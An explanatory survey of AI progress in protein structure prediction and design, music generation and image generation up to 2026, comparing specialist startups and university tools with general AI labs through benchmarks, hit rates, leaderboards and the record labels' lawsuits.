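Unlike AlphaFold 2, Meta's ESMFold does not need an alignment of related sequences. Meta's researchers first trained a protein language model by hiding some amino acids in each sequence and having the network guess them from the rest. To guess well, the network has to learn which positions depend on one another, which is much the same information AlphaFold 2 gets from the alignment. A second network then turns the language model's internal values into coordinates.

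Skipping the database search made ESMFold much faster but somewhat less accurate. In Meta's paper (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2023), ESMFold averaged a TM-score of 0.83 on a set of newly measured proteins, against 0.88 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.82 for RoseTTAFold. On the harder targets from the 2020 contest, ESMFold averaged 0.68 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.85. The gap was probably widest for proteins with few relatives, because the language model's training data also included few similar proteins. The speed let Meta predict more than 600 million structures, mostly of proteins from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory.

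Meta dropped the team behind ESMFold in 2023, but the work continued outside the company, and a successor, ESMFold2, came out in 2026. It uses a 6-billion-parameter language model that took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, according to the *ESMC 6B* model card on Hugging Face. That is about a fortieth of the training computation above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

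### AlphaFold 3 and the open reproductions

AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins but not how small molecules, which include most drugs, attach to them. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drug-like molecules, DNA, RNA and ions. It replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model, a network that starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement. On PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–drug structures, AlphaFold 3 placed about 76 percent of the small molecules within 2 Å of their true positions.

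At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited the number of daily predictions, allowed only a short list of small molecules and banned commercial use. *Nature* had published the paper without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the journal that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial drug research. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code, but it gave the trained model only to academics who applied to use it for non-commercial work.

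Other groups soon reproduced much of AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, a San Francisco startup, released Chai-1 in September 2024, about four months after AlphaFold 3, and reported a score of 77 percent on the PoseBusters benchmark, level with the original. In November a group at MIT released Boltz-1 with its training code and a licence that allowed commercial use. Its successor, Boltz-2, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds. ByteDance built another open version called Protenix. Drug companies could use these reproductions but not AlphaFold 3 itself.

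Newer open models have passed AlphaFold 3 on at least one task. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), a report from Anthropic, compared models on a public set of 3,532 designed proteins, of which 391 had bound their target in the laboratory. On average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the real binders near the top, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, ESMFold2 scored 0.61, and a combination of ESMFold2, its faster version and Protenix scored 0.66. The test slightly favoured the newer models, because Anthropic ran each of them five times and kept the best run, while the AlphaFold 3 figure came from a single run with three samples.

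### What prediction still gets wrong

The 2024 round, CASP16, confirmed that the original problem is close to solved. Entrants predicted the correct overall fold for every single-protein target, according to the *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, and many used AlphaFold 3 in their methods. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) found barely any room for improvement in predicting the backbones of single proteins.

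Predictions were much worse for complexes of molecules. CASP describes a plateau after the jumps of 2020 and 2022, and calls antibodies bound to their targets a major failure area for current methods. On RNA and DNA, deep learning usually did no better than older techniques, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known. Deep learning predictions for small drug-like molecules often fell short of experimental accuracy. The organisers therefore focused the 2026 round, CASP17, on these weaknesses. They also first released complexes without the number of copies of each chain, so entrants had to predict it, and then released the same targets with the number.

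A team from Zheng Wei's group at Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first on several of CASP17's main tasks, according to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. The team led on single proteins, on complexes overall and on immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. Its software, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate structure. Xinhua's information came from the supercomputing centre, and its report gives ranks without scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. Still, the latest independently assessed lead in structure prediction belongs to a university and a public computing centre, not to a general lab or a startup.

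Isomorphic Labs makes the largest claims of 2026, but it tested its system itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic in 2021 to apply AlphaFold to drug discovery. It works only in biology, but it belongs with the general labs because Alphabet owns it. In February 2026 it described a set of models called IsoDDE. On one test, Runs N' Poses, it reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy for the protein–drug pairs that least resemble structures available for training.

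The second test had 334 unfamiliar pairs of antibodies and their targets. Isomorphic counted a prediction as successful if it got the contact between the two proteins nearly exactly right, meaning a score above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale called DockQ. IsoDDE succeeded 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. Since no system can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, Boltz-2 succeeded in at most 5 percent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in at most 43 percent. The 19.8 ratio therefore reflects Boltz-2's poor performance as much as IsoDDE's strong performance. These ratios also imply that AlphaFold 3 succeeded more than eight times as often as Boltz-2, so the open models had not caught up on antibodies. Isomorphic has not released IsoDDE, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

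### Designing a protein

Prediction means finding the shape a known protein sequence folds into, while design means finding a sequence that will fold into a shape that does a particular job, such as gripping a protein on a cancer cell. Researchers can compare a predicted structure with a measured one, but they have to make a designed protein in a laboratory to see whether it works. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised both, with half going to Baker for design and half to Hassabis and Jumper for prediction.

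Universities led in design. The usual method has three stages:

1. A generator proposes a backbone that would fit against the target. Baker's laboratory released RFdiffusion for this in 2023, and it works by diffusion, like the last stage of AlphaFold 3.
2. Another network chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. The standard tool is ProteinMPNN, also from Baker's laboratory. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, in *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, noted that researchers had made nearly all earlier laboratory-tested designs with physics-based software.
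3. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold folds the proposed sequence, and the designers discard candidates whose predicted shape does not match the plan.

The laboratory then makes the remaining designs, and the share that bind their target is the hit rate. Startups have raised this rate for antibodies, which are hard to design because they bind through flexible loops. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), Chai Discovery reported a 16 percent hit rate for its model Chai-2 after testing at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets. The company said this was over 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. Larger companies also compete. NVIDIA reported hit rates of up to 63.5 percent in *Proteina-Complexa*, from a campaign with 133 targets, though that figure is the best case, not the average.

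### General models start designing

OpenAI's first protein work also used a narrow model. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a 2025 model that OpenAI trained on protein data for work with a longevity startup. OpenAI then turned to its general models. In its study *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without calling any specialist biology model during the design step.

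In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind them. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35, or 10.9 percent, showed binding. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 binders for the immune signal IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA.

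GPT-6.2 did only the first stage of the three-stage method, designing the protein shapes. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), specialist models did the other two, supplying the amino acid sequences for those shapes and choosing which candidates went to the laboratory. The specialists' screening greatly affects the hit rate because it removes most of the failures before they are counted.

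凤凰网科技 compares GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent hit rate with the 19 percent in RFdiffusion's original paper. The comparison is loose because laboratories differ in what they count as binding, but the two studies shared three targets: PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA. Only 9 of GPT-6.2's 35 hits were on those targets. On the evidence so far, GPT-6.2 was probably worse at this task than RFdiffusion, a specialist tool from 2023.

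In the second experiment, the GPT-6 models rewrote the sequences of the loops that six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, use to bind their targets, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. They also rewrote fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and about two-thirds still worked. These rates are much higher because each design began with a protein that already bound its target. The sequences of approved antibody drugs are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

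In computer tests, OpenAI's best internal model did better than some specialist models. On MotifBench, which asks for a new protein built around a fixed fragment, 43.7 percent of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, because Baker's laboratory has since released RFdiffusion3. OpenAI also warned that some of its benchmark results may reflect memorised answers.

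Anthropic tried the opposite approach three months earlier. Shanehsazzadeh gave two Claude models a 16,000-word prompt on running a design campaign, a cloud computing budget and a list of 16 targets. People chose the targets and ordered the proteins, and Claude made every design decision in between. It picked where on each target to bind, installed open specialist models, ran them and ranked the results. Two independent laboratories tested the designs. One target clumped and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound, and only one of those targets had no binder.

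| System | Year | Who made the shapes and sequences | Task | Hit rate | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2023 | Specialist models | Small binding proteins | 19% | 5 |
| Chai-2 | 2025 | Specialist model | Antibodies | 16% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | 2026 | Specialist models, run by Claude | Small binding proteins | 27% | 15 |
| GPT-6.2 | 2026 | GPT-6.2 for shapes, specialist models for sequences | Small binding proteins | 11% | 5 |

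Some targets are far easier to bind than others, so the table is not a ranking. Results for the protein RBX1 can be compared more closely. In an open competition, 9 of 245 designs bound it, as did 28 of the 90 that Claude designed. Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that ran the competition and tested Claude's designs, found that Claude's hit rates were also higher than those in its other contests.

### Absorption or tool use?

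Claude's result came mostly from specialist tools. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argued that Claude had not learned protein physics but had organised models that protein designers already use routinely, and that the novelty was letting a non-expert direct them in plain language. By Anthropic's own count, 704 of the 1,315 designs had shapes from four generators built at the University of Washington, Columbia and MIT, and another 358 came from ByteDance's PXDesign. A variant of ProteinMPNN generated 86 percent of the sequences. Anthropic excluded AlphaFold 3's trained model because of its licence, so the most famous specialist system contributed only indirectly, through open models that copied its design.

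Claude still did skilled work. It had to choose where to bind and when to stop refining, which normally takes an experienced designer even when the tools are supplied. But experts had written much of that experience into the prompt, and the work took a lot of computing. Horsman estimated that one 48-hour run used 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips.

OpenAI's study is better evidence for absorption, because GPT-6.2 produced the shapes itself. The general models are far weaker at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which oaoage lists among the study's limitations. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in December by giving 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the CASP16 targets and barring them from using other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 GDT when it could search databases of known sequences and structures,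 and 24.1 when it could not. On AlQuraishi's scale, 56.9 means the layout is roughly right, and 24.1 is little better than a guess. The agents came near AlphaFold 3's score when the databases held a close match, but scored less than half as much as it did when a search found nothing.

With more training, general models may catch up with specialist ones. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) describes an existing chat model trained to fold proteins from its own internal values. The model was about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated model from Apple, and could also explain in ordinary language what a protein does. *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* (Губайловский) reports that new Claude models predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialist networks. These results show that a general model can learn protein biology, but SimpleFold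 is not the leading predictor, and no general model has matched AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar structures.

General models had not replaced specialist tools for structure prediction by December 2026, and had replaced them for only parts of protein design. For someone who wants a working protein today, a general model is most useful for running specialist tools. A safety evaluation of Claude without those tools would therefore have missed most of what it could do in August. The tools are free to download, and most open biological models have no safeguards against misuse.

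## Music, 2020 to 2026

In April 2020, OpenAI's Jukebox produced songs with recognisable singing. More than three years passed before a startup, Suno, let anyone generate a finished song by typing a sentence. Copyright, the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the delay.

### Jukebox: nine hours for one minute

Most earlier music programs wrote notes for a synthesiser to play, so they couldn't produce singing. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) generated the sound itself. A four-minute song at CD quality is a list of about 10 million numbers, far more than a neural network could take in at once, so Jukebox compressed the music first. One network replaces each very short slice of sound with one of 2,048 learned codes, and another turns the codes back into sound. Microsoft's VALL-E later used a similar coding method.

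OpenAI compressed each song at three strengths. The bottom level has one code for every 8 audio samples, the middle level one for every 32 and the top level one for every 128, which works out at about 5,500, 1,400 and 345 codes a second. The top codes sound noisy when decoded but preserve melody and singing, while the lower levels hold the fine detail. Jukebox generates from the top down:

p(song) = p(top) · p(middle | top) · p(bottom | middle, top)

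A 5-billion-parameter model generates the top codes one at a time, based on the artist, genre and lyrics that the user supplies. Two smaller models then generate the middle and bottom codes.

For training data, OpenAI scraped 1.2 million songs from the web, half of them in English, and paired them with lyrics from the site LyricWiki. The final model used only the English songs, because that made the singing intelligible.

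Jukebox's top-level model could process only about 24 seconds of music at a time. Harmonies stayed coherent as a song went on, but choruses never repeated, because the first chorus was already outside that window. Generating one minute of music took about an hour for the top-level codes and eight hours for the rest, so a three-minute song took more than a day.

OpenAI released the code and model files, so outsiders with the necessary hardware could run Jukebox, though slowly. OpenAI's announcement, *Jukebox*, reports that ten musicians who tried the system did not find it immediately applicable to their work. Its slowness and weak song structure are enough to explain why it stayed a research project.

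### MusicLM and MusicGen

In December 2022 two hobbyists, Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros, released Riffusion. They had retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw spectrograms of music, which software then turned into short clips. Google's much stronger MusicLM appeared a month later.

Few recordings come with good written descriptions, which makes it hard to train a model to generate music from text. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem with MuLan, a network that gives a piece of music and a matching description similar codes. During training, MusicLM received the MuLan codes of each recording, so it needed no captions. When a user typed a prompt, it received the codes of the text instead. One network then wrote 25 codes a second for the overall structure, and others wrote 600 codes a second for the sound. Google could therefore train on five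 million clips of uncaptioned music, totaling 280,000 hours.

In a listening test, people judged which of two clips better fitted a description, ignoring sound quality. Each source took part in 600 comparisons. Real recordings won 472, MusicLM won 312, Riffusion won 158, and Mubert, a service that assembles sounds recorded by musicians, won 97.

Google's team also checked whether the model had memorised its training music. They gave it up to ten seconds of a training track, had it continue for five seconds and compared the continuation with the original. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1 percent matched approximately. The closest approximate matches were mostly repetitive passages, and the test covered only the codes for structure, so the finished audio would differ more. But 1 percent of five million clips is 50,000, a large number for a company with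 record labels as business partners. The paper cited the risk of misappropriating creative work and said Google had "no plans to release models at this point". In May 2023 Google opened a limited public test that blocked requests for vocals or named artists.

Meta chose its training data more cautiously than Google and released more. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) described MusicGen, which replaced MusicLM's chain of models with one. Meta's audio compressor turns music into four streams of codes, each with 50 codes a second. MusicGen staggers the streams by one step, so a single network can predict a code for all four at once while still taking the earlier streams into account. Meta trained it on 20,000 hours of mostly instrumental music that it owned or had licensed, about a fourteenth of Google's total. MusicGen could not generate convincing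 vocals. Meta published the source code and the model files, though the licence for the files barred commercial use.

### What Suno and Udio offered

Suno's four founders, including chief executive Mikey Shulman, had worked together on transcribing earnings calls at Kensho, a company that builds AI for finance. Suno released an open speech model, Bark, in April 2023 and then offered a music generator through the chat service Discord. In December 2023 it opened a website and became available inside Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Version 3, released in March 2024, let both free and paying users make two-minute songs.

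Udio opened to the public in April 2024. David Ding and its other founders had left Google DeepMind to start the company. Udio made clips of about 30 seconds, which users could extend piece by piece.

Suno was the first music generator in public use that let people with no musical training describe a song and soon hear it with lyrics, a plausible singer, a full backing track and a recurring chorus. More than 100 million people have used it, according to company figures in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). It had more than 2 million paying subscribers and annual recurring revenue above $300 million by February 2026, and investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June.

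Neither company has published its methods. Suno's Bark model, whose code is public, predicts audio codes in sequence, as Jukebox did, so Suno's first songs probably came from a similar design. Early versions of Suno relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT for lyrics.

The clearest account of Suno's training data comes from a court filing summarised in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). In it, Suno admitted that it had built its models from millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with a downloading program called YT-DLP. Suno also learns from its users by making two versions of every song and recording which one the user prefers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

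### The labels' suits and the licences

On 24 June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York for copying the labels' recordings to train AI music generators. A summary by the law firm Manatt, *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, lists songs the labels said the generators had closely imitated, including Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". Suno replied that its training was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

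The AI companies gained a precedent in June 2025, when a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was "quintessentially transformative" (Fortune, 2026). The labels argue that music is different because Suno's songs compete with the recordings it trained on, whereas Claude's output did not resemble the books (Music Business Worldwide, *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*).

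Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies, and in September 2025 the labels accused Suno of a similar offence, ripping songs from YouTube. The judge let them add that claim in August 2026. It may weaken Suno's fair-use defence, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026).

The potential damages have also grown. The first case covers about 560 recordings. The second, which Universal and Sony filed on 18 September 2026, covers 60,202, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum is about $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second, which is well over Suno's valuation. Courts rarely award the maximum on such a scale, but the risk gives Suno a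 strong reason to settle. On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Suno lost a case in Munich on 31 July to GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) called the ruling a landmark. Round Hill, a music publisher, sued in August for damages that it says could reach $1 billion.

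Settlements have changed both products. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and has since signed licences with Warner, Merlin and Kobalt. Udio's users can no longer download their songs or release them elsewhere. Sony is still suing, and filed a second New York case in 2026, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and later signed deals with BMG and the distributor Believe. It kept downloads but set a monthly cap on them, and it agreed to watermark its songs. On 9 September 2026 it launched v6 and retired all its earlier models. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno now shares revenue with the rights holders.

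The labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). A complete break from Suno's older models would be hard to show in any case, because many of the user preferences that Suno learned from were choices between songs those models had made.

### Google's return and the latest rankings

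Google introduced its first Lyria model in November 2023, in a YouTube experiment that let about 100 American creators make short clips with the AI voices of nine consenting artists. Lyria 2 reached Google's business customers in 2025. Google released the technology to a mass audience only on 18 February 2026, when Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) announced in *A new way to express yourself* that the Gemini app could make 30-second tracks from text or a photo. Gemini is a general model, but the app makes music with Lyria 3, a specialized one.

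Chinese general labs have entered too. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2024 report on ByteDance's Seed-Music and a 2026 report on Alibaba's Qwen-Music. Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI, valued at $500bn, reportedly working on generative AI music tool* relayed a 2025 report that OpenAI was planning a music product, but OpenAI does not seem to have launched one by early December 2026.

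Artificial Analysis ranks music by blind votes. The scores for songs with vocals come from its *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, and those for instrumentals come from an older list, the *Instrumental Leaderboard*, which predates v6.

| Developer | Kind of company | Best model with vocals, 3 November 2026 | Best instrumental model, 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Specialist startup | v6: 1,144 | V5.5: 1,171 |
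| Kunlun Tech | Platform company | Mureka V9.5: 1,102 | Mureka V9: 1,177 |
| Google | General lab | Lyria 3.5: 1,051 | Lyria 3 Pro: 1,102 |
| ElevenLabs | Specialist startup | Eleven Music v2.5: 1,016 | Eleven Music v2: 1,050 |
| MiniMax | General lab | Music 3.0: 1,000 | Music 2.6: 1,063 |
| StepFun | General lab | Not listed | StepAudio 3 Music: 1,113 |

The two columns use different reference points, so scores can be compared only within a column. Kunlun Tech, the Chinese internet company behind Mureka, also develops language models, but its older businesses make it a platform company.

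Suno clearly leads on songs with vocals. Its margin over Mureka is larger than the 18-point error on each score, and listeners would choose Suno's v6 over Google's best model about 63 percent of the time. Suno's free model, v6-mini, scored 1,132, tying v6. On instrumentals, Suno and Mureka were tied in September, and Google's newest model, Lyria 3.5, ranked below the older Lyria 3 Pro.

These votes measure first impressions better than whole songs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, tracks last about three minutes, but an evaluator may vote after hearing ten seconds of each. A song that deteriorates in its second minute could still win. Models on the vocal leaderboard also write their own lyrics, so their scores partly reflect lyric writing.

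### How much of it people hear

Deezer, a French streaming service that detects and labels AI music, was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026. Those tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. If that rate still held, legitimate streams of AI tracks could have been as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

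The figures probably understate interest in AI music, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and cannot count what people play inside Suno or Udio. Udio no longer lets users take songs off its site. Still, the number of uploads is a poor measure of audience size.

### Did legal caution keep the general labs out?

The evidence that caution slowed the general labs comes mainly from Google. In January 2023 it had a strong model and a huge training set, but it named misuse of creative work as a risk, and its public test that May blocked singing. Meta used only music it had rights to. Microsoft had the money to build a generator but put Suno's in Copilot instead.

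OpenAI was not noticeably cautious with Jukebox in 2020. It trained the model on scraped songs, let users ask for the style of Frank Sinatra or Céline Dion, and released it for free. Jukebox was too slow and too limited to become a product. Google was not withholding an equivalent of Suno either. "MusicLM: Generating Music From Text" listed lyrics, better vocals and song structure as future work, and those features made Suno popular.

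General labs have faced lawsuits over music even when they avoided generating it. On 28 August 2026, music publishers belonging to Sony and Warner sued Anthropic, which is known for its language models and not for music, over "tens of thousands" of copyrighted works, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026).

Caution probably explains much of the delay between 2023 and 2025, but it also made the models less capable. Meta chose to train MusicGen on licensed, mostly instrumental music, so the model could not sing. Google had no mass-market music product until 2026, so it could not learn from millions of users choosing between two versions of a song, as Suno did. Caution alone cannot explain why Google still trailed Suno and Mureka nine months after putting Lyria in the Gemini app. Sound Machines (2026), a music technology newsletter,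 guessed that Google had trained Lyria 3 Pro on publicly available YouTube data. If so, Google was still behind even after becoming less cautious.

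## Images, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 OpenAI was the first to show a model that could draw almost anything from a written description. A German university group and several startups then made such models available to the public, and startups had the best ones in 2023 and for most of 2024. General labs retook the lead in 2025 by building image generation into their language models. These general models have absorbed image generation more than speech synthesis or music.

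### DALL-E, the first demonstration

Earlier image generators could do well on narrow subjects, such as faces, but produced blurry or muddled pictures from open-ended captions. DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, could draw an avocado-shaped armchair.

DALL-E treated a picture as a kind of text. One network divided a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and replaced each square with one of 8,192 learned codes, much as Jukebox had done with sound. A second network of 12 billion parameters then worked like a language model, taking a caption and predicting the picture's 1,024 codes one after another. OpenAI had trained it on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. For many of its published examples, OpenAI generated 512 pictures per caption and kept the few that CLIP, another of its models, scored as the best matches.

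OpenAI never released the full model, so DALL-E was a first demonstration but not a first public use.

### How diffusion works

Most of the image generators that followed used diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures, train a network to estimate the noise, and then run the process in reverse, starting from noise alone. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley proposed the method in 2015, and a Berkeley team made convincing pictures with it in 2020.

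Each training example mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0 at the last, where almost none of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy picture xₜ, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise ε. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate over a very large number of pictures and all noise levels.

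If a pixel has a value of 0.8 at a step where aₜ is 0.64, and the noise is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the software can recover the original exactly, because (0.94 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.8.

A very noisy image could have come from thousands of different pictures, so the network's first estimate leads to a blurred average of them. The software therefore removes only a little noise, has the network estimate again, and repeats. The layout appears first, then the detail. The 2020 version took 1,000 steps, and later methods cut that to 50 or fewer.

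A further trick makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate = without + w · (with − without)

When w is 1, this equals the estimate with the prompt. Stable Diffusion's usual w was about 7.5, which gives pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

### Why a compressed space made it cheap

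The network has to process the whole picture at every step. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and most of them encode fine texture that hardly affects what the picture shows.

Latent diffusion, which a group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich published in December 2021, first trains a separate network to compress pictures and restore them. In Stable Diffusion, the compressed version is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 in all, 48 times fewer than in the original picture. The model removes noise entirely on this small grid, and the restoring network runs once, at the end, to turn the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion could therefore run on a good gaming graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, said it cost about $600,000 to train.

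### Waiting lists and open doors

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, in April 2022. It admitted people gradually from a waiting list to limit misuse while it learned how they would use the system. Google followed in May with Imagen, which reduced the computation diffusion requires by generating an image 64 pixels wide and enlarging it with two more diffusion models. Raters in Google's own test preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and the biases in images scraped from the web.

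Midjourney, a small self-funded company in San Francisco, let anyone join the Discord test of its image generator from 12 July 2022. On 20 July, OpenAI began charging for DALL-E 2 and inviting a million people from its waitlist. Stable Diffusion's model files became free to download on 22 August, and OpenAI dropped its waitlist on 28 September. OpenAI has some claim to the first public use, because selected outsiders had been using DALL-E 2 since April. But Midjourney was the first that anyone could use, about a week before OpenAI began its million invitations.

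Stable Diffusion won its audience despite lower picture quality than DALL-E 2. In late September 2026, DALL-E 2 still had 542 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 455, which means voters would prefer DALL-E 2's picture about 62 percent of the time. But people could run Stable Diffusion at home for free, retrain it on their own pictures and build products on it, as Riffusion's two creators did for music. They could also switch off its safety filter, and some used it to make sexualised images of real people.

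### Who made Stable Diffusion

Several organisations can claim a share of Stable Diffusion:

- **The Munich group**, led by Björn Ommer, invented the method. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer wrote the latent diffusion paper, and the group had done much of the earlier work at Heidelberg.
- **Runway**, the video startup, employed Esser, who developed the first public versions with Rombach.
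- **Stability AI**, a London startup, supplied the computing power and most of the publicity.
- **LAION**, a German nonprofit, compiled the captioned pictures used in training.
- **OpenAI** contributed without taking part, because the first versions used its openly released CLIP model to interpret prompts.

The startups soon disagreed over who could publish the model. When Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022, Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. Artificial Analysis now lists that version under Stability AI alone. The method came from a university, and the public release came from a university and two startups together, with no general lab planning either.

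### The specialists' lead, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI put DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023, which gave it a far larger audience than any startup had, but it did not make the best pictures. *Image Generators in the Arena* reports that in the 2024 image arena, Midjourney v6 narrowly led Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3, and DALL-E 3 was a distant third, barely ahead of Playground v2.5, an open model from another startup. The ranking did not reflect Midjourney's main defect, its slowness, because voters saw only the finished pictures. Midjourney took 85 seconds per picture, more than four times as long as DALL-E 3 and 13 times as long as Stable Diffusion 3.

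After leaving Stability AI, Rombach, Blattmann and Esser launched Black Forest Labs, a German startup, in August 2024 with a family of models called FLUX.1. The company sold the best version, released a second for non-commercial use and gave away the fastest under a fully open licence. xAI, a general lab without an image model of its own, put FLUX.1 into its Grok chatbot the same month.

The September 2026 leaderboard rates models from every year on one scale, so it can show when the lead changed. The last column of this table gives the expected win rate under the Elo formula, based on the rating gap between the best general-lab model and the best specialist-startup model released by that date.

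| By | Best general-lab model | Best specialist model | Votes the general lab would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | DALL-E 2: 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1: 548 | 49% |
| End of 2023 | DALL-E 3: 776 | Midjourney v6: 874 | 36% |
| August 2024 | DALL-E 3: 776 | FLUX.1 [pro]: 890 | 34% |
| End of 2024 | Google's Imagen 3: 915 | FLUX1.1 [pro] Ultra: 893 | 53% |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1: 1,010 | Reve Image: 912 | 64% |
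| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5: 1,105 | FLUX.2 [flex]: 1,027 | 61% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5: 1,195 | FLUX.2 [flex]: 1,027 | 72% |

The early rows are rough, partly because the board omits Midjourney's 2022 versions and people may judge old pictures more harshly now than they would have at the time. Still, the specialists' clear lead lasted little more than a year. Google narrowly passed them with Imagen 3, an image-only diffusion model, before any language model drew pictures well, and the large jump came a few months later.

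### Language models learn to draw

In a system like Stable Diffusion, a small text model such as CLIP converts the prompt into a list of numbers, and the image network receives no other information about the prompt. CLIP was trained only to match captions with pictures, which it could do fairly well without using word order. Generators that relied on it often confused a red cube on a blue one with a blue cube on a red one, and rendered the text on signs as gibberish.

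On 12 March 2025, Google made available an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that could generate images, and OpenAI added GPT-4o image generation to ChatGPT on 25 March. In both, the language model itself produces the image, so it can use what it learned from text, such as how to spell a word or what belongs in a diagram of a cell, and everything earlier in the conversation. A user can therefore upload a photo, ask for one change, and then ask for another.

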